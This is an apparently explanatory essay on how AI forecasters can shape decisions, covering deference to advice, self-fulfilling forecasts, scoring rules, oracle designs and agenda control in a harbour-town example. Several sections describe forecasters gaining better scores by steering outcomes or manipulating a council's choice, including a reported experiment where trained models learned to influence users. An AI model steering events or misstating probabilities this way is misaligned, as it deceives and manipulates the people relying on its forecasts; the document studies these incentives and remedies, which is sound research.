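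In a close vote, the difference between those figures could matter. Suppose one undecided councillor will support the port only if she thinks it has a better than even chance of meeting the target. Her own estimate is 40%, and the forecaster's is 60%. If she gives the forecast a weight of 0.55, she ends at 51% and votes for the port, but with a weight of 0.41 she ends at about 48% and votes against it.

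People can also learn how much weight advice deserves, but only if they find out whether it was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions with two possible answers, then had them discuss five with an AI adviser. The researchers told some advisers always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%. In a separate experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

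These were puzzles rather than forecasts, and the advisers were trying to persuade. But the result about feedback probably applies to forecasts too, which is a problem for the harbour town. The council will wait ten years to learn whether the port met its target, and if it builds the port, it will never learn whether the 25% forecast for the campus was right.

Advice can also make people decide when they would otherwise have held back. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy only partly corrected this. If councillors react the same way, a forecast might end a debate that they would have done better to postpone.

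*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) offered participants two boxes and let them take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, but did not show them the prediction. Box B supposedly held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who were told that a random wheel had determined its contents. In a larger follow-up, the figures were about 43% and 15%. There was no real prediction system, so the label "AI" was enough to change people's choices. In descriptions of everyday situations such as a job interview, however, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's.

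Experiments like these probably overstate the effect in institutions, where the best evidence comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score much simpler than an AI forecaster, helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the score's recommendation, so they could compare the same judge's decisions with and without it. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that the randomised trial found providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. Judges probably agreed with the score in most cases anyway, like Dahl's drivers, who would have kept to the right without being told.

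When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. A council that has stopped reading the forecaster's reasons may behave differently from a judge who has to hear the case. In either setting, though, a high rate of agreement between forecasts and decisions is poor evidence of the forecaster's power.

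### Forecasts as cover

Sometimes a forecast comes after the real decision. If most councillors already want the port, they may commission a forecast to cite when the campus's supporters complain. AI forecasts are so cheap that the council could buy them from several companies and publish the one it liked best.

One test is to ask what the council would have done if the forecast had been the opposite. If it would have backed the port anyway, the forecast did not change the councillors' minds. The forecast may still have changed the outcome if it persuaded some opponents to give up when they would otherwise have been strong enough to stop the port. In that case it helped the council to prevail, and the power belongs to the council.

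The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks prediction has long served this purpose. In the podcast interview *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says that rulers in ancient Greece and Rome could justify a decision by consulting a priestess. Modern officials, who had neither divine right nor votes behind them, turned to statistics. Today a company can blame its algorithm. She argues that a human being remains responsible in each case.

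### Are predictions commands?

Véliz goes further in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026. She argues that predictions sound like descriptions but cannot be facts, because the future has not happened yet. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use language to do things as well as to describe them. An official who pronounces a couple married is marrying them, and a parent who tells a child to clean a room is giving an order. Véliz says in the interview that many predictions are "veiled commands", and that even "it's going to rain tomorrow" really means "take your umbrella".

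Véliz worries most about predictions about people, because people react to them. A forecast of rain does not affect the rain, but investors may flee a country when a financial agency predicts trouble there. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026), she writes that believing predictions uncritically "amounts to obeying in advance". One of her examples is a technology executive who says his product will be the most important in human history. If people believe him and buy it, they help make the prediction true.

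The executive's prediction fits her theory well, because he wants something from his listeners and presents it as a fact about the future. A manager's "you'll have this finished by Friday" fits for the same reason. The rain forecast does not fit, because a forecast, unlike a command, leaves people to choose what to do according to their own aims. Someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, while a gardener puts away the hose.

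Some predictions about people are not commands either. A teacher who tells a student "you're going to fail" may well discourage the student, but is not ordering the student to fail and may be hoping for the opposite. Austin himself distinguished what speakers do in saying something, such as giving an order, from what they bring about by saying it, such as causing alarm. Véliz is right that predictions about people often change behaviour, but changing behaviour is not the same as giving an order. She allows, in an interview with Five Books, that a prediction can also be a warning or an estimate.

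Forecasts come closest to commands when they are attached to rules, even if they are about things rather than people. A drought forecast in Mauritania triggers a series of payments almost as an order would. Véliz gives a good example involving people. In Britain, she says, legal insurance may cover a case only if the insurer sees at least a 51% chance of winning, so a wrongdoer need only make the claim against them slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The forecast can then stop someone from going to court, but only because of the insurer's rule.

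Her critics have concentrated on the claim about facts. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), a review, objects that some statements about the future seem plainly true, such as that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. That is a rather easy case, since arithmetic does not depend on the date. Defenders of forecasting have a better reply in Tetlock's tournaments, which asked questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within twelve months (Econlib, 2015). Unlike commands, answers to such questions can be scored, and forecasters who predict what they want rather than what they expect will tend to lose.

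This answers Véliz's remark in the podcast that predictions cannot be verified or falsified, at least for questions with a clear deadline. It does not help someone whom a lender turns away because of a predicted default, since nobody will ever know whether that person would have repaid. Véliz also accepts more forecasting than her slogans suggest. When McBrien asked why people could not both predict and prepare, Véliz said they should, and that she checks her weather app every day. She also praised using AI to predict which molecules might make good antibiotics, because scientists then test them in the laboratory.

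### When a forecaster prevails

An arbitrator has power over both sides of a dispute, even without caring who wins, because both must accept whichever ruling the arbitrator chooses. A trusted forecaster has this first-face power only if people openly disagree, the forecast decides between them, and the forecaster could have given a different figure knowing roughly what would follow.

The first two conditions are quite realistic. A forecast can be decisive because a rule ties the decision to it, or because it sways one undecided councillor. The third is usually not met, because a forecaster that reports its best estimate doesn't choose what to report. It therefore only informs those who do have power, such as the government that set the 50% threshold.

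That would change if the forecaster knew about the threshold and had some freedom over its answer. In the port grant example, 49% and 52% were both defensible summaries of the same five models. If the system could choose between them, knew that only one would bring the money, and had users who never checked its reasons, it would decide the dispute much as an arbitrator does. None of the studies on advice and deference tested a forecaster in that position.

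## Self-fulfilling forecasts: when several futures would each prove the forecaster right

In the port grant example, a forecaster could choose between 49% and 52% because nobody could tell which was better. A forecaster can also face a choice between two very different figures, either of which would turn out to be right if published. This can happen when people react to a public forecast.

A *performative forecast* is one that changes the chance of what it forecasts. Some are self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Other performative forecasts are self-defeating. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents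 it.

Forecasts about whole societies work less directly. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, stresses that a price can help bring about an outcome only if people read it as informed opinion and then traders, journalists, donors and politicians change what they do. A high price can also make the favourite less likely to win, if supporters decide the race is over and stay at home.

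Some self-fulfilling forecasts are useful. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became the industry's shared plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

### The 1954 theorem

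In 1928 Morgenstern concluded from effects like these that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two 1954 papers argued otherwise, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, in which voters may join the expected winner's bandwagon or rally to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the result the two papers shared.

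Let f be the published forecast, between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the true chance once people have reacted to it. A forecast is *self-consistent* if R(f) = f, so it is still correct after people react. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The fixed-point theorem shows that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump.

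The proof uses the gap R(f) − f. Because R(f) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at least zero when f is 0 and at most zero when f is 1. A continuous gap must therefore equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, and there R(f) = f. Equivalently, any unbroken curve that stays inside a square and runs from its left side to its right side must touch the diagonal.

If a policy takes effect at a threshold, it can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the government gives emergency aid to any port whose forecast chance of success is below 50%, and a port has a 70% chance of success with the aid and 30% without it. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a true chance of 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to a true chance of 30%.

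Even when R is continuous, the theorem guarantees only that a self-consistent forecast exists. It does not provide a method for finding one, and there may be several.

### Three futures for one port

Suppose that the harbour town's port has a 10% chance of meeting its jobs target if no investors commit money to it, and a 90% chance if all of them do. More investors commit when the published forecast is higher, and the share who commit is 3f² − 2f³. This is an S-shaped curve, on which investors respond most to changes around 50% and hardly at all to changes near 0 or 100%. The port's true chance is then

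R(f) = 0.1 + 0.8(3f² − 2f³)

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because a port is a better investment for each bank if the other banks are lending too.

For the same site, town and investors, three different forecasts are self-consistent, at about 15%, 50% and 85%. If the forecaster announces 15%, about 6% of the investors commit and the true chance is 15%. If it announces 85%, about 94% commit and the true chance is 85%.

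The council published 60%, which is nearly self-consistent because it leads to a true chance of 62%. If the forecaster corrected its figure to 62%, the true chance would rise to 64%. Further corrections would raise it to 66% and, after ten in total, to 82%, close to the 85% where it would settle. Starting from 40%, the same process would pass through 38% and 36% and settle at 15%. So 15% and 85% are stable, and 50% is the tipping point between them.

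Developers already make such corrections when they adjust a system to its past record. With many similar towns, a developer would notice that ports given a 60% chance of success succeeded 62% of the time, and would raise the forecasts. Each correction would make the next forecast match the record more closely, but the starting figure would have determined which future the towns got.

### What an accuracy score rewards

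Accuracy may not settle which forecast to publish. If the true chance is R, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is R(1 − R) + (f − R)². The first term is the penalty for uncertainty, which even a perfect forecaster incurs. The second is the penalty for announcing a forecast other than R.

| Announced chance | True chance after the reaction | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for error | Expected Brier score |
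|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 0.092 | 0.005 | 0.097 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 62% | 0.236 | 0.000 | 0.236 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 97% | 90% | 0.092 | 0.005 | 0.097 |

The two stable forecasts have the same expected score, so accuracy gives a forecaster no basis for choosing between them. The forecaster can score better than either by announcing 3%, which deters nearly all the investors and makes the port's failure more certain. This reduces the expected penalty from uncertainty by 0.033 and adds only 0.005 for error. Announcing 97% improves the score equally by making the port's success more certain. A forecaster rewarded only for its Brier score would therefore announce 3% or 97%, misstate the port's chance by about seven percentage points, and have no reason to care whether the town got its port.

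*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. When forecasters cannot influence the event, a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives them their best expected score for honesty. When they can, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, under fairly mild assumptions. This can happen even when there is only one self-consistent forecast and the world dampens the forecast's influence.

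For yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score, they show that the error is at most the outcome's sensitivity to the forecast multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. For the 3% forecast, this limit is roughly 0.15 × 0.47, or 0.07, which accounts for the whole seven-point error. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, combined across all five outcomes, averaged 0.10.

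In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably ruins it.

A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a human expert might earn millions for precision near two-thirds and a few cents for precision near one-half. They also still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error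 arbitrarily small in every case.

Users also cannot discount every confident forecast, because the direction of the distortion depends on how people react. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compared two kinds of reaction. In the first, the true chance moves towards the forecast, and the forecaster scores best by exaggerating. If an event would have a 60% chance without the forecast, and the forecast counts for a quarter of the final chance, the forecaster scores best by announcing 65%, which produces a true chance of about 61%. In the second, a confident forecast makes the result less certain, for example when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect an easy win, and the forecaster scores best by understating its confidence.

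Chan's remedy is to pay forecasters a fixed fee and fine them if an audit finds that they misreported. This might work for a bank's chief economist, but Chan admits that it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm. The auditor would also already need a good idea of the true probability.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to split a change in a forecaster's score into the part due to learning and the part due to steering. Suppose the forecaster has been announcing 15% for the port and switches to 3%. If the chance stayed at 15%, the new forecast would be worse, with an expected score of 0.139 instead of 0.125. But the investors' reaction lowers the score by 0.042, to 0.097. Someone who looked only at the scores would see an improvement of more than a fifth and might attribute it to a better model.

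*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a forecaster could come to steer events without anyone designing it to. A system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies might favour systems that happen to steer. A system trained only on past events, which its forecasts could not affect, might go on pursuing a good score after its developer releases it and its forecasts can influence what happens.

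These are possibilities, and Hudson does not report that any commercial forecaster does this. Most tournament questions concern events that one bot's forecast can hardly affect. But the incentive grows as more people act on the forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes this point with the example of a highly trusted system that predicts the stock market and could improve its accuracy by making the market more predictable.

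### How steering can pass for skill

The 1954 theorem did not show how to find forecasts that stay accurate once published. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find calibrated ones, even if it does not know how people will react and their reactions change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. The forecaster needs many cases to learn from and must be able to randomise. It works through the cases in order, choosing each forecast to offset earlier errors. For each new case after that, it picks one of its earlier forecasting rules at random. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it.

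Randomising solves the emergency aid problem. If the forecaster announces slightly less than 50% for a randomly chosen half of the ports and exactly 50% for the rest, the first group succeed 70% of the time and the second 30%. Overall, the ports succeed half the time, so the forecasts pass any test that treats 49.9% and 50% as the same.

Forecasts can be calibrated and still tell a town almost nothing, as an example from Perdomo shows. In it, the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50% and one point lower than any forecast above that. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and a tiny bit more is calibrated, but has an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is no better than guessing and about the worst score available. Announcing 0% or 100% would score 0.01.

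Calibration also hides a forecaster's influence. Perdomo points out that when outcomes match the forecasts, an observer may conclude that the forecaster has no effect on events and "It's just a great predictor". If 85% of the ports given an 85% chance of success do succeed, the forecaster will seem good at recognising promising ports, though many of them might have failed with a forecast of 15%. An investigator can't tell from the track record whether the forecaster predicted the successes or helped cause them, and would have to vary the forecasts and see whether the outcomes changed.

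Researchers disagree about whether steering is bad. Perdomo thinks a good predictor of social events should use its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose concern is AI safety, treat any incentive beyond honest prediction as a problem. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar split between an "appraisal" view, which welcomes performative effects that do good, and a "mitigation" view, which tries to cancel them. They cite Khosrowi's objection that appraisal lets people's values undermine the credibility of models, while mitigation may give up benefits.

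In the port's case, accuracy is a weak reason to steer the outcome. A near-certain failure scores as well as a near-certain success, so justifying either one requires a reason other than the score.

### Forecasts with conditions

One remedy is to make a *conditional forecast*, which gives the chance of an outcome if someone takes a stated action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads the government to order social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is for few cases, the government doesn't order distancing and cases rise. No unconditional forecast can be right here, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

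This works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions it states. The harbour town's forecasts fail that test. The 60% was conditional on the town choosing the port, but the banks read it too, and it included no condition about what they would do. A better forecast would be "10% if the town chooses the port and no investors commit, 90% if it does and they all commit". Publishing those figures would not make either wrong. The council could also see from them that it should try to get commitments from the investors before it votes. But it would no longer have a single number to compare with the campus's, and somebody would still have to judge what the investors were likely to do.

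The condition also has to cause the difference in outcomes. If towns tend to build ports when trade is booming, ports will have a good record partly because of the boom, and a forecast based on that record will overstate how much building a port would help a town in a slump. Boeken and colleagues' results about decisions assume that no hidden factor like this affects both the choice and the outcome.

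Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a way to manipulate decisions, which Othman and Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose the true chances are 50% for the port and 25% for the campus, and the council will choose whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the council to choose the port and expects a Brier score of 0.25, because no event is harder to predict than one with a 50% chance. If the forecaster instead gives the port 20%, the council chooses the campus. The 25% forecast for the campus is correct, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19. The town never builds the port, so nobody can check the false 20% against an outcome.

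Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen option turns out, with an accuracy bonus too small for the forecaster to gain from a worse option. The council would have to put a number on the value of every outcome, including those it finds hard to compare, and know the smallest gap between its options. The second is to score only the error and leave out the penalty for uncertainty, so that an easier question brings no advantage. This requires at least two observed results for each option the council chooses, but the town has only one waterfront site and will use it once.

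A council could also choose at random, giving even the worst option some chance, so that any forecast could be tested. Few voters would accept housing, which has a 10% chance of providing the jobs, because it was chosen by a die roll. Hudson's more general objection is that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action.

### Forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and scoring each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by getting the council to choose an easier question, because the others find it easier too.

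In the example above, suppose both forecasters give the port 20%. The council chooses the campus, the two are equally accurate, and each scores zero. But either could do better by honestly giving the port 50%. If the council goes by the most favourable forecast for each option, it then chooses the port. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Hudson proves that when the forecasters all know the same facts, the council chooses the option it would choose if it knew the truth. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this.

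Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without competition became very accurate about whatever the user chose, because they had learned to influence the choice. They became less accurate about the other actions, and the user's results stopped improving. When models were trained in competition, their accuracy about the other actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also largely stopped the manipulation in models that had already learned it.

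The theory depends on forecasters having the same information, though in the experiment the method still worked when their predictions differed somewhat. A more serious problem is that the list of actions may be too coarse. Hudson imagines a professor choosing a restaurant. If the forecasts do not specify the meal, a forecaster can still influence what the professor orders by predicting that the professor will not enjoy it. "Build the port" is also too coarse, because it covers futures with many investors and futures with few. If both forecasters announced 3%, either could gain by moving towards the true 10%. But if both announced 15%, or both announced 85%, they would be honest and score zero.

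### Answers that cannot affect the outcome

AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem in oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to make them safer than systems that act, but their answers can still change the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for limiting this influence, assuming an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would manipulate people if that earned it a reward.

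A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the event, and automatically rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and steering the people who do read it would not increase its reward.

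A counterfactual oracle's answer is honest but may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple system to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its errors fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For example, one company would have made a profit of 6 without a published prediction, but it made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. Similarly, if the port would have a 30% chance without a published forecast, the oracle would announce 30%, and the investors' reaction would lower the true chance to about 27%.

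The design suits warnings better than investment advice, because an official who asks about an epidemic wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the system's planning, so no real user has to go without an answer.

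In the original design, when an answer is hidden, people must actually go without it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second. This rule would be hard to enforce now that another forecast costs a few dollars, and the council would have to follow it for ten years.

Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of safe answers, perhaps just "yes" and "no", which leaves little room for persuasion or hidden messages. But they say the worst questions for it are those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, since the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The question about the port is of this kind, because a single "yes" or "no" could be enough to move the investors towards one stable future or the other. *Fundamental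 Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists performativity among the fundamental problems with oracles.

### Which face of power is this?

When a forecaster announces 15% rather than 85%, nobody loses a vote and the port stays on the council's list. The first two faces of power therefore don't cover the announcement, although either could apply later if the council used the figure to reject the port or drop it from discussion.

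The third face comes closest, because the forecast shapes what people believe and leaves them little to fight about. A banker who reads 15% and declines to lend is acting sensibly, given what the other bankers will do. The fit is imperfect because third-face power usually suggests that someone has misled people about their own interests. Here everyone's belief is true, and the forecast doesn't have to change what anyone wants, since the investors still want a profit and the school-leavers still want jobs. It is best described as third-face power over beliefs alone, which the forecaster exercises by saying something true. This classification is an inference from Lukes's theory, which he did not develop for such cases.

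Power still requires somebody who can choose between the futures and roughly foresee the result. A forecaster whose forecast drifts from 40% to 15% through routine corrections greatly influences the town but has no power over it. It would have power if it knew that 15% and 85% would both come true and could pick one. An honest forecaster normally has only one figure it can report, and therefore no performative power, but here it has three, because 15%, 50% and 85% would each come true if reported.

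People could use the same choice. If the council learned that forecasts of 15% and 85% would each prove accurate if published, it could publish only the 85% and attract the investors. A university governor who wanted the site for the campus could publish only the 15% and keep them away. Ten years later, the port's success or failure would not show that either had misled anyone.

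## Agenda control: who chooses the questions and the options

The harbour town's council asked how likely each option was to provide 1,000 jobs within ten years, and the port came first. If it had asked how likely each was to house 500 families, housing would almost certainly have come first. Even if an honest forecaster answered both questions accurately, the option that came first would depend on which question the council asked.

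*Agenda control* is the ability to choose the questions asked, the options compared or the order in which choices are made. It is the most thoroughly studied part of the second face of power. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He pointed out that both sides in a college debate accept the motion in advance, while political opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because the choice of issue already helps one of them. He also thought that no institution treats all conflicts equally, just as the rules of football don't treat all kinds of violence equally, and he described organisation itself as "the mobilization of bias". For example, if a town hall sends every project to its finance committee first, costs will get a lot of attention.

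Voting theorists use a narrower definition. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) defines agenda control as the influence someone has over a vote by deciding alone which alternatives come up and in what order. The one restriction is that the status quo must always be among the alternatives. With forecasters, the choice of question matters too, because a forecast covers only the question that was asked.

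Agenda control differs from agenda-setting, media researchers' term for influencing what people regard as important. Walter Lippmann suggested in 1922 that the press might have this influence, and *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* tested it. When viewers judged the president's performance, they gave more weight to problems that had featured prominently in the evening news. A local newspaper that reports on unemployment all year may make residents care more about jobs, but it leaves all three options on the council's list. The council can remove an option without changing anyone's priorities. A published forecast about jobs could both draw attention to jobs and give the council a reason to shorten the list.

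### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose that the council has 15 members, in three groups of five, who rank the options as follows:

- Group A prefers the port, then the campus, then housing.
- Group B prefers the campus, then housing, then the port.
- Group C prefers housing, then the port, then the campus.

The port beats the campus by ten votes to five because groups A and C prefer it. The campus beats housing by the same margin with the votes of A and B, but housing beats the port with the votes of B and C. Every option loses to one of the others, so the majority has no favourite.

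Declaring one option unfeasible therefore decides the winner. The port wins if housing is ruled out, the campus wins if the port is ruled out, and housing wins if the campus is ruled out. Group A can get its port without persuading anyone that ports are good, because it only needs a forecast that rules out housing. The forecaster's 10% for housing would do that if the council had a rule against considering any option below 20%.

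Trying to use this effect can also backfire. Suppose Group C, hoping to help housing, persuades the council to ask about homes instead of jobs. The port might score close to zero and drop out, while the campus survives because of its student flats. The campus, Group C's least favourite option, would then beat housing by ten votes to five.

The order of voting is just as powerful. If the council first chooses between the port and the campus, and then puts the winner against housing, the port wins the first vote and housing the second. Whichever option enters last wins, unless councillors anticipate this and vote tactically. Group A, which likes housing least, could vote for the campus in the first round, and the campus would then beat housing. But a chair who expected such tactics could pick a different order, and in this example each of the three options wins under some order even when everyone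 votes tactically.

Many disagreements contain no cycle. If group C ranked the campus second and the port third, the campus would beat both rivals. As long as everyone voted sincerely, changing the order of the votes or removing a rival would not affect the result. A forecast could change it only by ruling out the campus. Studying the forecaster alone would therefore not show how much power the agenda gives, because that also depends on what the voters want.

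### McKelvey's theorem and a flying club

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that cycles become much more extensive when policies can vary in two or more ways, such as the size of the port and the number of homes beside it. Unless one policy can survive a vote against every other, which is very unlikely, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore get nearly any result by putting the right proposals to a vote in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the theorem to a very wide range of preferences and noted that the votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

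For example, three districts of equal size might share a £9 million grant, starting with £3 million each, and vote for whichever proposal gives them more. The chair first proposes £4 million each for the first two districts and nothing for the third, and the first two vote in favour. The chair then proposes £5 million for the first district, nothing for the second and £1 million for the third, which the first and third support. The last proposal gives the first district nothing, the second £1 million and the third £2 million, and the second and third vote for it. After three majority decisions, every district has less than it started with, and the chair has £6 million left for something else.

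Real districts would probably notice. As Feld and colleagues point out, the theorem assumes that the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences, and that voters support any proposal that is even slightly better for them, without thinking ahead or making deals. It also assumes no limit on the number of proposals or on how different they may be. Under normal British and American parliamentary procedure, the last vote includes the status quo, so a new policy has to beat it to pass. The districts would then have kept their £3 million each. Feld and colleagues also prove that when voters' preferences come close to having a stable middle, moving policy away from the centre of opinion usually takes a long series of proposals or wild swings between them.

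In later models, the setter regains some of her power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) drops the assumption that setters must fix their proposals in advance. A setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote obtains her favourite policy, even from voters who think ahead, if for every other policy there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer.

AI forecasters could make such a setter more realistic. The hardest requirement in McKelvey's theorem is knowing how everyone will vote, and a forecaster could estimate the votes of 15 councillors for a few dollars. A chair could ask for new estimates after each round. No study appears to have tried this, and the forecasts would need to be accurate on close votes, where errors matter most.

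The best-known practical demonstration comes from a flying club whose members included Michael Levine and Charles Plott. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the club was to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, which members disagreed about strongly. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They designed a sequence of questions for the meeting, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

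One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen with a different agenda, so they followed it with laboratory experiments. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that the limits of those circumstances were unknown. They had succeeded at the club without controlling how members voted or saying anything false about an aircraft.

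### Making the alternative look worse

Controlling the agenda can also benefit a proposer when there is only one vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who offer voters one budget to accept or reject. These officials, such as school superintendents, may sincerely believe that more spending would benefit the community. If voters reject the budget, a fallback applies, such as last year's spending or no spending.

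Suppose the harbour town holds a referendum on its flood defence budget. The median voter wants to spend £10 million, with half the other voters wanting to spend more and half less. If the proposal is rejected, the budget will be £6 million. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, £14 million is as good for her as this fallback, because both are £4 million from what she wants. The proposer can therefore get a budget of up to £14 million passed. In general, if the median voter's ideal is m and the fallback q is below it, the limit is 2m − q. If the fallback were £10 million, the proposer couldn't get any other budget passed.

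This formula assumes that the voter's dislike is symmetrical, but Romer and Rosenthal's main result, that the proposer can gain more when the fallback is worse, does not depend on that assumption. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the old one's condition, provided the project was worth doing. Yet voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, because rejecting the plan would leave them with it.

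Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know the fallback. If they don't, a trusted forecast can change the limit without changing the fallback. Suppose the forecaster says that the government will withdraw most of its support after a rejection, leaving the town with £2 million. If the median voter believes this, the limit rises from £14 million to £18 million. If she moves only halfway from her own estimate to the forecast, as people in experiments often do, she expects a fallback of £4 million and the limit is £16 million.

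If the forecast is wrong and the fallback is still £6 million, she may approve a budget £8 million from her ideal to avoid one only £4 million away. She will probably never find out, because the town will not see what would have followed a rejection. The extension to forecasts is an inference from the model, but it suggests that what will happen if people say no deserves more attention than it usually gets.

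Evidence from Oregon supports the theory's claim about fallbacks. Before 1987, many of the state's school districts had a very low fallback budget, or none, if voters rejected their proposed budgets. A new rule then guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the rule sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

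Forecasts can also work against a proposer. Lupia (1992) shows that, under certain conditions, any uncertainty among voters can leave them with a choice between the status quo and whatever policy the agenda setter likes best, even if hardly anyone else wants it. An independent forecast that reduced voters' uncertainty might therefore weaken the agenda setter, provided someone other than the proposer asked for it. In the flood referendum, a second forecaster who correctly put the fallback at £6 million would return the limit to £14 million.

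### Questions about American democracy

The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, a public series of forecasting questions, is a real example of how people choose questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus built it with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. It opened in December 2025 with a $10,000 prize fund. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), it has 39 questions, each asked about both 2025–2026 and 2027–2028.

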